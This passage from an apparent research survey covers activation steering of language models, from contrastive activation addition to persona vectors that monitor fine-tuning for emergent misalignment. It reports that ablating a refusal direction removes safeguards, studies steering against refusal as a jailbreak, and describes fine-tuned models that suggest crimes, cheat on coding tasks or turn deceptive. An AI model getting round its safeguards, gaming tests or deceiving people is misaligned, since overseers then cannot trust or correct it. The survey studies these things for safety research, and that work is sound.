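The method that became the standard for later comparisons is simpler than any of these except the reading vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, returned to the plain mean difference and made the two prompts in each pair almost identical. Each pair repeats one multiple-choice question and ends with a different answer letter. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. For corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept such changes, the positive prompt ends in A (yes) and the negative one in B (no). With p for the question, c⁺ and c⁻ for the two letters, and a for the activation at the letter, the steering vector at a given layer is:

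v = average over all questions of [a(p, c⁺) − a(p, c⁻)]

Because the two prompts in each pair differ only in their last letter, subtracting their activations cancels out topic and phrasing. The letters still differ, and A and B always form separate clusters in the activations. That difference averages out only if A is the positive answer about as often as B. The earlier experiments by Turner and colleagues used a single pair of prompts and added the vector at the start of the text, while Panickssery and colleagues used hundreds of pairs and added it at every token after the user's prompt.

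The paper tests seven behaviours on 50 unseen questions each. In the 13B version of Llama 2 Chat, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 57% to 83%, and subtracting it lowered it to 45%. For survival instinct, the figures were 35% without steering, 63% with the vector added and 28% with it subtracted. The paper describes the steering as consistent across all seven behaviours, but the results for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) don't quite fit. The probability of the sycophantic answer fell from 63% to 60% when the vector was added and to 56% when it was subtracted.

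The transfer to ordinary text is more impressive than the scores, because a vector built from single letters might have affected only multiple-choice answers. When a user proposed eating only dessert, the 7B model called it a great idea with the sycophancy vector added, and with the vector subtracted it explained why it couldn't recommend the diet. GPT-4's average rating of sycophancy in open-ended answers rose from 0.58 to 1.26 out of 10. The average rating for refusal stayed at 4.62.

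### Choosing the layer, the tokens and the strength

To choose where to steer, Panickssery and colleagues added the vector once and subtracted it once at each layer, then kept the layer with the largest effect. This was layer 13 in the 7B model and usually layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model. Activations for the positive and negative answers began to separate about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal in the 7B model, the separation appeared suddenly at layer 10.

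Steering may work best at certain layers because the model has formed the concept by then but has not finished using it. A vector extracted at layer 13 also worked at other layers, and better at some earlier ones, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. Panickssery and colleagues suggest that the model may already have used the relevant information by that point. However, they used the same multiplier at every layer, and activations grow larger with depth, so a layer that performed poorly might have done well with a different multiplier. According to Wehner and colleagues, other teams choose layers by the accuracy of a probe or by which words score highest when they convert the vector into scores over the vocabulary.

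Steering is commonly applied to every generated token. Panickssery and colleagues thought that this repetition limited how strongly a model could be steered before its text deteriorated, and suggested steering fewer tokens. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, tested the idea by steering only one or five tokens, starting with the last token of the prompt. They tested four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on five tasks: safety, sentiment, politeness and two ways of formatting the answer to a maths problem. Steering so few tokens often kept much of the control gained from steering every token, and it reduced the models' accuracy less. Steering every token still gave stronger control in some cases.

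In the formatting tasks, steering stopped before the model had worked through the problem but still influenced how it wrote the final answer. Zhu and Zhu suggest that steering may alter some lasting internal state, or it may alter the first few words, which then guide the rest. In one of their examples, steering only the last prompt token made the model begin with "Sorry", and a full refusal followed without further steering. Their experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

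A stronger push can partly make up for a shorter one. Later tokens receive information from earlier positions through attention, which gives each position a weight. Suppose an experimenter adds a vector at strength λ to several positions, and wants a single position j to have roughly the same influence on a later token. Zhu and Zhu derive the strength β that the single position needs:

β = λ × (total attention weight on all the steered positions) / (attention weight on position j)

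If five positions get equal weight, a push at just one must be five times as strong to match pushing all five. The formula matches the output of only one attention step, and a perfect match might bring back the damage that comes with steering every token. For the behavioural tests, Zhu and Zhu tried a range of strengths and chose among them based on the results.

**Strength.** Almost every team sets the strength by trial. Panickssery and colleagues scaled their vectors to the same length across behaviours and then limited the multipliers, because larger ones produced worse text in the judgement of both GPT-4 and human readers. A multiplier that works in one model can be far too weak or too strong in another whose activations have a different typical length. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, avoid this by making the push a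 fraction of the activation it changes. With h for the activation and u for the unit steering direction, the rule is:

h′ = h + α ‖h‖ u

An α of 0.3 then adds a vector 30% as long as the activation, in any layer or model. They try eleven values of α from 0 to 1.

### The refusal direction

In the best-known steering result, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found in each a single direction that largely determined whether the model refused a request (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*). Removing the component along this direction from a model's activations made it stop refusing harmful requests, and adding the direction made it refuse even harmless ones.

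Together, these results are stronger evidence than showing only that adding the direction changes behavior. In Zou and colleagues' terms, the first is a termination experiment, which shows that the models needed the direction to refuse, and the second is a manipulation experiment. The intervention had little effect on the models' other abilities, so it did not work simply by damaging the models in general. Arditi and colleagues concluded that current safety fine-tuning is brittle because so much of its effect depends on one direction out of thousands.

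Later work has qualified the claim that refusal has a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals based on safety, on the limits of what a model can do, and on requests too vague to answer. It reports a different direction for each kind, with the safety-related directions closer to one another than to the rest. Steering along any of them nevertheless gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Removing directions, however, left several components of refusal in place. The paper attributes these results to a common core shared by all kinds of refusal, with further components that shape how the model refuses. One vector can therefore turn refusal on or off even if the model represents refusal with several components.

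### Using a subspace to clean the direction

All of these methods rely on the mean difference, which also includes any other features that happen to accompany the concept in the examples, so steering adds those features to the text too. Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), from Xenos and colleagues, uses examples of many other concepts to identify which parts of the difference belong to the target concept.

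The first step replaces the usual negative examples. The experimenter averages the activations for each concept, then averages those averages to get a grand mean, μ. The target's displacement, δ, is its own average minus μ. The next step measures how far each concept's activations extend from μ along every possible direction. For one concept, a matrix S holds this information:

S = average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ

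For any direction u of length 1, the number uᵀSu is the mean squared distance of the activations from μ along u. CCS subtracts the other concepts' average matrix from the target's, with a weight r:

A = S(target) − r × average of S(other concepts)

A direction now scores well if the target's activations extend far along it and those of the other concepts don't. CCS takes the k best directions that are perpendicular to one another, which are the leading eigenvectors of A and which together span a subspace. It keeps only the part of δ inside that subspace. If the k directions are the columns of a matrix W, the steering vector is:

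v = W Wᵀ δ

The subspace filters the difference vector, and steering still uses one vector at one layer. In the earlier example of contamination, the difference between honest and dishonest prompts was (3, 4), where the 3 came from the length of the answers and the 4 from honesty. If texts about other concepts also vary widely in length, the first axis scores badly, and projecting onto a subspace along the second axis leaves (0, 4). If only the honest and dishonest answers varied in length, the method would have no basis for rejecting the first axis.

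Xenos and colleagues ran a similar test on a real model. For ten concepts, they drew about 90% of the training examples from one group of topics. The uncleaned vector, δ, then had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the direction for that group, and its steering score was 46% lower than with balanced examples. The CCS vector, computed without topic labels, had a similarity of 0.07, and its score fell by 12%.

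In the main comparison, CCS beat six other steering methods on all four sets of tasks with each of three models (8 to 9 billion parameters). The largest gains were on AxBench, where a judge model rates whether a text expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. There, CCS scored 48% to 70% higher than the next-best steering method and 75% to 151% higher than the mean difference. In a smaller study, 23 human raters ranked the five methods they saw in the same order as the judge model. In 20-turn conversations, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 93% to 80% with CCS, and from 36% to 10% with the mean difference.

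Part of the advantage comes from tuning. CCS has two extra settings, k and r, which Xenos and colleagues chose separately for each AxBench concept. On Gemma-2-9B, it scored 0.84 out of 2 with that tuning and 0.70 with the same settings for all concepts, compared with 0.53 for the next-best method and 0.48 for the mean difference. Most of the gain on that model therefore remains without per-concept tuning. CCS still scores lower than simply asking for the concept in the prompt, which scored 1.03 on the same model.

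### Strength that depends on the context

Even with a cleaner direction, steering can push too far. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that contrastive activation addition doesn't account for how much of the behaviour the model already shows, and that the strength setting therefore doesn't fully determine how the steered model behaves. In the two-dimensional example, the push of 2 that brought (2, 1) into the honest range would move the honest mean from a reading of 4.8 to 6.8, higher than the reading of either honest example.

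Unlike steering with a constant strength, prompts seem to affect some tokens much more than others. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured how an instruction shifts a model's activations by running the model on the same response with and without the instruction. This shift is close to a contrast vector, except that the second prompt omits the instruction instead of reversing it. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model told to be sycophantic, the shift was large at some tokens and almost absent at others. Heyman and Vandeputte trained a steering method to imitate this pattern by setting the strength at each token from that token's activation. It outperformed steering methods with a constant strength, especially in comparisons limited to coherent text.

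Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, keep the direction fixed and learn only the strength. They first extract a unit direction d from labelled prompts at each layer, then train a second vector c, the sensing vector, which computes the strength from the current activation:

h′ = h + (c · [h, 1]) d

The 1 appended to h lets c include a constant. If the other entries of c are zero, the method reduces to a fixed push. With d = (0.6, 0.8), a sensing vector c = (−0.6, −0.8, 4.8) would give a strength of 4.8 minus the current reading. It would push (2, 1) by 2.8, raising its reading to the honest average of 4.8, and would not move an activation already at that average. Training may not produce this rule, because it adjusts c to make a set of example answers more probable. The model's weights stay frozen during training, and ten examples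 per task were enough.

Hsu and colleagues tested the method on 11 tasks, including step-by-step reasoning, translation, writing C++ code and giving cheerful reviews, without mentioning these tasks in the prompt. Average accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B rose from 65.1% with a fixed strength to 86.5% with the method. With the mean difference as the direction, it rose from 69.0% to 82.2%. The gains were concentrated in complex tasks. Across four models, the score for step-by-step maths rose from 42% to 76%, while the score for changing a review's sentiment rose by only 1.5 points and the score for writing in a pompous style fell by almost 5. The method can also steer in different directions within one answer, such as making one field of a structured record positive and the next negative. Training the sensing vectors for the 7B model took about three minutes per task, while searching for the best fixed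 strength took an hour.

As a control, Hsu and colleagues repeated the experiment with random directions, which have no connection to any task. The control makes it harder to infer what a direction means from its effect on the model when used for steering.

| Model | Extracted direction, fixed strength | Extracted direction, context-dependent strength | Random direction, fixed strength | Random direction, context-dependent strength |
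|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.1% | 86.5% | 32.0% | 72.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.4% | 88.0% | 35.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8% | 83.6% | 24.7% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.3% | 58.9% | 22.9% | 46.5% |

Random directions rarely worked at a fixed strength, so success with an extracted direction in that setting is good evidence that the direction matters. When the strength was learned, random directions worked surprisingly well, and in Qwen2.5-7B they did better than the extracted direction did at a fixed strength. Much of the effect evidently comes from the sensing vectors, which learn when to steer at each layer, so a direction that steers successfully with a learned strength may have no meaning of its own.

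Fine-tuning can also produce steering directions. Hsu and colleagues trained LoRA and ReFT, a related method that adjusts activations instead of weights, in their smallest forms, which learn just one direction per layer. On ten of the tasks in Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA averaged 78.8% and ReFT 76.8%, compared with 64.0% for a fixed push along the extracted direction. Hsu and colleagues then used the same directions as monitors. They projected the activation for a prompt onto each direction and predicted from that single number whether the concept was present. Guessing would be right about half the time.

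Averaged over the layers of Qwen2.5-7B, the extracted directions were 96.1% accurate, compared with 70.6% for directions from LoRA, 68.9% for those from ReFT and 66.4% for random ones. The test favours the extracted directions because they came from labelled prompts of the same kind, while LoRA and ReFT learned only from example answers. The gap was much smaller at the best layer, where the extracted directions scored 98.9%, those from LoRA 94.9% and random ones 92.4%. A high score at one well-chosen layer is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents the concept, since a random direction can score almost as high.

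## The view that directions are tools to be judged by tests

Random directions steered surprisingly well in Hsu and colleagues' control experiment, so a direction may be useful even if it doesn't represent anything. A researcher could therefore treat a concept direction simply as a tool and test whether it works better than simpler methods, such as a written instruction or fine-tuning.

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to stop flattering users and must choose between a steering vector and an instruction in the prompt. It needs to know how often the chatbot still flatters users with each one, and what else each one changes. It can measure both without knowing whether the model stores flattery as a direction, so the results would hold even if the linear representation hypothesis were false. The company would still need these measurements if the hypothesis were proved, because a direction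 that really represents flattery might work less well than the instruction.

Beating a simple alternative is harder than beating an unsteered model, and beating an unsteered model shows only that the vector has some effect. The drawback of this view is that a test supports conclusions only about conditions like those tested. People who don't understand why a direction works can't predict where it will fail, so they have to test it again whenever the conditions change.

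### Steering and detection on 500 concepts

*AxBench* (2025) applies this approach to two open Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Its concepts come from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Each item has a short, automatically generated description, such as "terms related to apple trees". The benchmark has 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model. Each method gets 144 training examples per concept, and the response expresses the concept in half of them.

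In the steering test, a method has to work the concept into the model's answers to unrelated instructions. There are ten instructions per concept, five for choosing the steering strength and five for the score. A judge model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (C), for following the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

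If any rating is 0, the score is 0, as when an answer ignores the concept or expresses it in gibberish. An answer that follows the instruction fluently but only partly expresses the concept scores 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. The detection test measures how well a method separates texts that express a concept from texts that don't.

The table gives the original steering scores at layer 20. ReFT-r1, introduced with the benchmark, learns one direction per concept and trains it for both detection and steering. LoReFT learns a more flexible change to the activations.

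| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.714 | – |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Mean difference | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.151 | 0.191 |

Prompting scored about four times as high as the mean difference on the smaller model and more than three times as high on the larger one. Fine-tuning generally came second, although ReFT-r1 slightly outscored LoRA on the larger model. The sparse autoencoders scored lowest even though the concepts came from their own dictionaries. The mean difference did much better in the detection test. Zou and colleagues had found a similar pattern with logistic regression, which read well but steered poorly.

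### How later methods closed the gap

Better training accounts for much of the progress since then. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a single vector on pairs of answers, one with the concept and one without. The training made the answer with the concept more probable than the plain one when they added the vector, and less probable when they removed the activation's component along it. These vectors scored 0.606 on the 2B model and 0.892 on the 9B model. Prompting still scored higher on newer and larger models, with 1.547 against 1.269 on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

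A trained vector can also steer nearly as well as fine-tuning. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares a trained additive shift with LoRA on all 500 concepts for Gemma-2-2B and reports similar steering scores. The training settings for each concept were chosen using only the other 499.

Two methods published in May 2026 scored higher than prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte applied their imitation of prompting at every layer and reached 0.871 on the 2B model and 1.120 on the 9B model. The gain came from expressing the concept more strongly, but on the smaller model the answers became noticeably less relevant to the instructions. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) replaces the single push with several smaller ones, and a trained network computes each push from the concept and the current activation. This method scored 1.015 on the 2B model and 1.113 on the 9B model.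 Both methods adapt to the activation at each token, so their scores are weak evidence of what one fixed vector can do.

Sparse autoencoders have since done better at steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic descriptions of dictionary items with labels from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. An item active mainly in posts that users had tagged "baseball", for example, got that label. They also kept only items likely to affect the output and chose a strength for each one. The best items steered almost as well as LoRA, though less well than prompting. Some of the original failure therefore came from poor labels and poor selection.

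Jørgensen and Hansen add that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers trained these models to follow instructions. That concern matters to a researcher who wants to know what the activations contain, but for someone choosing a tool, the training is a reason to write a prompt.

### Comparing methods at equal cost

Steering a model more strongly usually adds more of the concept and does more damage to the text. If one method produces more of a concept but worse text, the reason may only be that its user chose a higher strength. In a fairer test, the experimenter adjusts each method until the text reaches the same quality, then compares how much of the concept each one produces.

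Heyman and Vandeputte did this for three personality traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. They searched for steering strengths that gave coherence scores just above and just below the target, then interpolated the trait score. For example, if a method scores 60 for the trait at a coherence of 84 and 80 at a coherence of 76, its estimated trait score at a coherence of 80 is 70.

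The chosen coherence level strongly affects the score. In Llama-3.2-3B, steering with the mean difference at one layer gave an average trait score of 46.1 out of 100 at a coherence of 80. The score fell to 28.9 when the text had to be as coherent as the output from prompting, which is a stricter standard for this model. Prompting scored 91.5, and the all-layer method scored 92.5.

Another option is to exclude concepts whose steered text falls below a quality bar. Xenos and colleagues tried this on 50 of the benchmark's concepts, with quality rated from 0 to 2. A bar of 1.0 made little difference, but above 1.2 the strongest steering methods lost the most. When the bar rose from 1.4 to 1.5, the advantage of principal component analysis over the unsteered model increased from 96% to 119%, but only because the stricter bar changed the test by removing concepts that the method handled badly.

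Steering can affect more than coherence. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma models. They measured fluency, knowledge, mathematics, refusal, social bias and truthfulness, among other things, and averaged eleven side effects. For methods with an adjustable strength, they tracked how this average changed as the concept became stronger. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting on either model without also causing larger side effects. Part of the advantage that some methods had over prompting on *AxBench* therefore came with side effects that the benchmark doesn't measure.

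The next table shows part of the comparison for Gemma-2-2B. The gain in concept and the losses in relevance are in points on the judge's 0-to-2 scale. The last column gives the share of the overall improvement that remained when the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English.

| Method | Concept gain, English | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages | Improvement retained |
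|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 92% |
| Heyman and Vandeputte, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 92% |
| *Beyond Steering Vector* | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 43% |
| Mean difference | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 46% |

With the mean difference, the concept appeared almost as strongly in the other languages, but the text lost more than twice as much relevance. The overall verdict in favour of prompting depends on weighting all eleven side effects equally. Yang and colleagues found that some steering methods beat prompting on particular abilities, so a user who cares about only one of those abilities might reasonably choose steering instead.

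### Side effects on safety

A change in safety behaviour could matter more than a loss of fluency. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five steering methods on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 18 datasets. These cover nine areas:

- refusal of harmful requests
- implicit bias, such as demographic stereotyping
- explicit bias, such as agreement with toxic statements
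- hallucinations that contradict the text supplied
- hallucinations with no support in any source
- social behaviours, such as sycophancy and prolonging a conversation unnecessarily
- reasoning
- epistemic integrity, which includes avoiding common misconceptions
- normative judgement, which covers moral choices and political views

They steered the models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, and measured what happened in the other areas. Reducing refusal is a way of jailbreaking the model, so this part of the study tests how easily an attacker could remove a safeguard. For the intended change, they divided the improvement by the room for improvement:

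effectiveness = average of (steered score − original score) / (1 − original score)

For the unintended changes, they took the root mean square across the datasets in all the other areas:

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 on the target gives an effectiveness of 0.5. If scores on two of four other datasets stay the same, one rises by 0.1 and one falls by 0.1, entanglement is about 0.07. Because the changes are squared, entanglement measures their size but not their direction, so readers need the individual results to see whether performance got worse.

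The best methods closed more than half the gap for refusal on the two larger models, but no method closed 20% of the gap for bias. Social behaviours declined most, by up to 76%. Removing refusal often worsened moral judgement, by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political views by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. In Qwen-2.5-7B, reducing implicit bias could increase explicit bias. Reasoning changed by less than 2% on average, so a developer who checked only reasoning would have missed nearly all of these changes.

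Siu and colleagues also tried to limit side effects in advance. They ran each combination of layer and strength on ordinary instructions and compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering. They rejected any combination for which the average difference, measured by KL divergence, exceeded 0.1. Dropping this limit made steering against refusal and hallucination more effective but often more than doubled entanglement. Even with the limit, changes in social behaviour and normative judgement exceeded 10 points on Llama-3.1-8B, so limiting the effect on ordinary instructions doesn't limit every side effect.

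Applying the vector only to prompts that resembled the target worked better for refusal, where it kept the full effect with little extra entanglement. It worked badly for bias because the bias questions looked too much like ordinary prompts. All five methods in the study are steering methods, so the results don't show whether a prompt with the same aim would have had smaller side effects.

### Steering in the wrong direction

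Average scores also hide differences between inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested contrastive activation addition on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions with two chat models. For each question, they applied the vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, measured how strongly the model preferred the answer that showed the behaviour, and fitted a straight line to the seven results. The slope is positive if the vector worked as intended and negative if it had the opposite effect.

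In several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half the questions. The average can still be positive in such cases. For example, if a vector raises the preference by 2 points on 55 questions and lowers it by 1 point on the other 45, the average change is +0.65 points.

Answer labels explained part of the variation. Tan and colleagues balanced the training examples so that A and B, or Yes and No, each stood for the behaviour equally often, but the models were still easier to steer when the desired answer had a particular label. The favoured label differed between datasets.

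Tan and colleagues then added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually still worked, but less strongly on average. The rank correlation between the two settings was 0.89 for Llama 2 and 0.69 for Qwen 1.5. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the vectors generalised best when the model already showed the behaviour without steering, which is when users need them least.

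Those models are now old, and the test covered only the choice between two answers. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used newer models that write out their reasoning. They gave each model a question with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. They steered the model to try to make it mention the cue in its reasoning, so that a reader could see what might have influenced the answer.

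Steering worked consistently only in Gemma-3 12B, the largest of the three models. It raised the share of answers that mentioned the professor cue by 26 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 10 on a set of reasoning problems and by 6 on graduate-level science questions. The 6-point rise is a net figure, since 22% of answers began to mention the cue and 16% stopped. Steering can therefore have the opposite of its intended effect, and not only in older models or on multiple-choice answers.

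Where steering did work, it transferred well. Vectors built from one cue or dataset did about as well on the others, and on MMLU four ways of constructing the vector gave gains of 24 to 28 points. Steering also seemed to make the model more likely to mention the cue, but not much more likely to follow it. On MMLU, the share of answers matching the cue rose from 32% to 35%, while the share of those answers that didn't mention the cue fell from 31% to 5%.

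The cause of the large differences between datasets is unclear. Nguyen and colleagues chose a separate layer for each combination of model, dataset and cue, so the choice of layer may explain some of the apparent effect of the dataset. Whatever the cause, a developer couldn't have used a good result on one model to predict the results on the other two.

### What steering offers that prompting doesn't

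A steering vector takes up no space in the prompt, which supporters of steering cite as an advantage, but the saving is often small. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports that its steering prompts averaged 93 tokens, about 1% of an 8,000-token context window. The saving could matter more if a developer wanted to control many behaviours at once.

More importantly, keeping the control out of the prompt makes it harder for users to override with instructions. Wu and colleagues compared vectors with system prompts for keeping particular content out of a model's answers. On ordinary requests to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, prompting did better, scoring 1.258 out of 2 against 1.031 for the vector. In a separate test with 20 rules, where users told the model to ignore its system prompt, the vector scored 0.734 and the better of two prompt placements scored 0.275. Against a different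 attack, which fills the prompt with examples of rule-breaking, the vector did about as well as a system prompt placed after the user's message.

Supporters also value being able to vary the steering strength continuously, since a prompt has no equivalent setting. Yang and colleagues confirm that raising the strength can make a model express a concept more strongly, though side effects generally grow too. At low strengths, some vectors improved unrelated abilities. The negative slopes that Tan and colleagues found limit this control, because turning up the strength may increase a behaviour on average while reducing it in the answer a particular user receives.

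A developer can combine prompting with steering, as Heyman and Vandeputte did in a test of formatting instructions. For Gemma-2-2B, accuracy rose from 66.8% with prompting alone to 83.2% with prompting and single-layer steering, while coherence fell from 88.6 to 84.5.

The best-supported argument for steering is that it can test causes. Rewording a prompt changes activations throughout the model, so the experimenter can't tell which change altered the answer. Adding a vector at one layer avoids this problem. Even a small effect can be informative if control vectors don't produce it, so a low benchmark score doesn't undermine this use of steering. But Siu and colleagues found that removing a refusal direction also made a model more sycophantic. This result shows that the vector affects both behaviours, but not whether the model represents them together.

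## The view that fixed directions can detect harmful change during fine-tuning

Siu and colleagues found that steering a model against refusal also changed behaviours they hadn't targeted. Fine-tuning can have similar side effects, and a developer who tests only the new task won't see them. To watch for them, the developer could extract concept directions before fine-tuning, keep those directions fixed, and measure each checkpoint's activations along them. (A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training.) If the measurement for harmlessness fell, for example, the developer would stop training and test the model properly.

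The probes that companies run on live traffic score one conversation at a time, whereas a training monitor scores the model itself. It usually averages the model's activations over a fixed set of prompts and compares the result with the average from before training.

### Emergent misalignment

The main test case is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code with security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. A follow-up, *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), recounts that the effect didn't appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material.

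Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on wrong advice in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on wrong car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonish ones. The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers, where the model gets a score but no bad examples to copy.

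The effect is far from universal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that in the original experiment, about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions chosen for their interesting results, but only 6% were on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times. All 12 models they trained on reckless medical advice, which is closer in subject to the test questions, became misaligned.

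The usual ways for a developer to notice harmful change during fine-tuning have weaknesses. The easiest is to watch the training loss, which measures how well the model predicts the example answers, but it falls as the model learns, whether those answers are good or bad. Task scores have the same weakness. In the insecure-code runs that ended in misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had learned 93% of the task on average before the misalignment appeared. With medical advice, it appeared after only 39%. They recommend stopping early, but a developer needs another measurement to know when to stop.

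Another option is to read the training data. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of business skills that turned out to have made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest when Anthropic trained the model on it. Ye and colleagues built thousands of ordinary-looking datasets with hidden side effects and asked machine-learning researchers to predict what some of them would do. The researchers were right in 63% of trials (guessing would have given 50%), and a leading language model was right in 86%.

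The most direct way to detect harmful change is to question each checkpoint and grade its answers, but this requires many answers if the bad behaviour is rare. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a test with 56 questions and 1,000 responses to each, or 56,000 graded answers for one model. During training, the experimenters cut this to 10 responses per question.

### Why a direction from before training might still work

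A fixed direction can detect the change only if fine-tuning strengthens something that the original model already represented. Wang and colleagues found evidence that it does, using a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-4o's activations for ordinary pre-training text. They compared the average activity of its 2.1 million dictionary items before and after fine-tuning, took the 1,000 whose activity had increased most, and steered the model with each.

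The item with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona", responded mainly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. The researchers suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters in pre-training, and that playing a malicious one makes the bad example answers more probable. Fine-tuning would therefore amplify that character, including its other habits.

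*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports a similar pattern in four open-weight models. Training amplified a few persona items, and steering with those items could raise or lower misalignment. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed persona directions across pre-training checkpoints and found that they were also informative in later stages of training. Both results make it more plausible that a direction extracted before a short round of fine-tuning will still be useful afterward.

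In one experiment, the persona reading was more sensitive than the behavioural test. Wang and colleagues trained separate models on different mixtures of good and bad answers. With only 5% bad answers, the toxic-persona reading rose substantially, while the misalignment score was 0%. Misaligned answers appeared when the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Because the experiment compares separate models, it doesn't show that the reading rises before the misalignment score within a single training run.

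The same reading rose in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on other tests. However, Wang and colleagues had selected this item by comparing models they already knew to be misaligned. They caution that the behaviour was known and easy to grade, and that the fine-tuning was brief enough to leave most of the model's representations unchanged.

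### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed a method that needs no sparse autoencoder. As Lambert (2026) describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the experimenter names and describes a trait, such as sycophancy, and a language model writes some system prompts that encourage the trait and others that discourage it. The persona vector is the mean difference in the target model's activations between its answers under the two kinds of prompt, taken from the layer where the vector steers the model most strongly.

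The vector has several uses besides steering. A reading at the last token of a prompt predicts how strongly the model will show the trait in its answer. Adding the vector during fine-tuning can also prevent an unwanted shift, because the model then has to move less in that direction to fit the data. The vector can also flag harmful training examples before training.

To screen an example, the experimenter compares the dataset's answer with the one that the model would have given. With x for the prompt, y for the dataset's answer, y′ for the model's own answer, a for the activation and v for the persona vector, the score is called the projection difference:

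score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the honesty direction was (0.6, 0.8). If the dataset's answer has the activation (2, 1) and the model's own answer has (4, 3), their readings are 2.0 and 4.8. The score is 2.0 − 4.8 = −2.8, which suggests that training on the example would make the model less honest. If the model's own answer also had a reading of 2.0, the score would be 0, because the two answers would not differ along this direction.

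*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) explains why such a simple score might predict the effect of training. Influence functions, an older method that needs more computation, estimate how giving one training example more weight would change a model's output. Kowal and colleagues replaced the output with the reading along a concept direction. They then reduced the formula to the projection difference by treating its two largest matrices as if they left vectors unchanged, and by assuming that the gradient at an activation is roughly proportional to the gap between the dataset's answer and the model's own.

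Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with the full method and 142 seconds with the projection difference. An even simpler score, which uses only the dataset's answer, not the model's own, took 57 seconds. This score would be 2.0 in both cases of the worked example, so it can't distinguish an example that would change the model from one that wouldn't.

To test the scores, Kowal and colleagues mixed benign and harmful examples in equal numbers, removed the ones with the highest scores, and retrained the model. This substantially reduced the trait in every setting. The full method worked best, and the versions that need less compute did about as well as ordinary influence functions in many settings.

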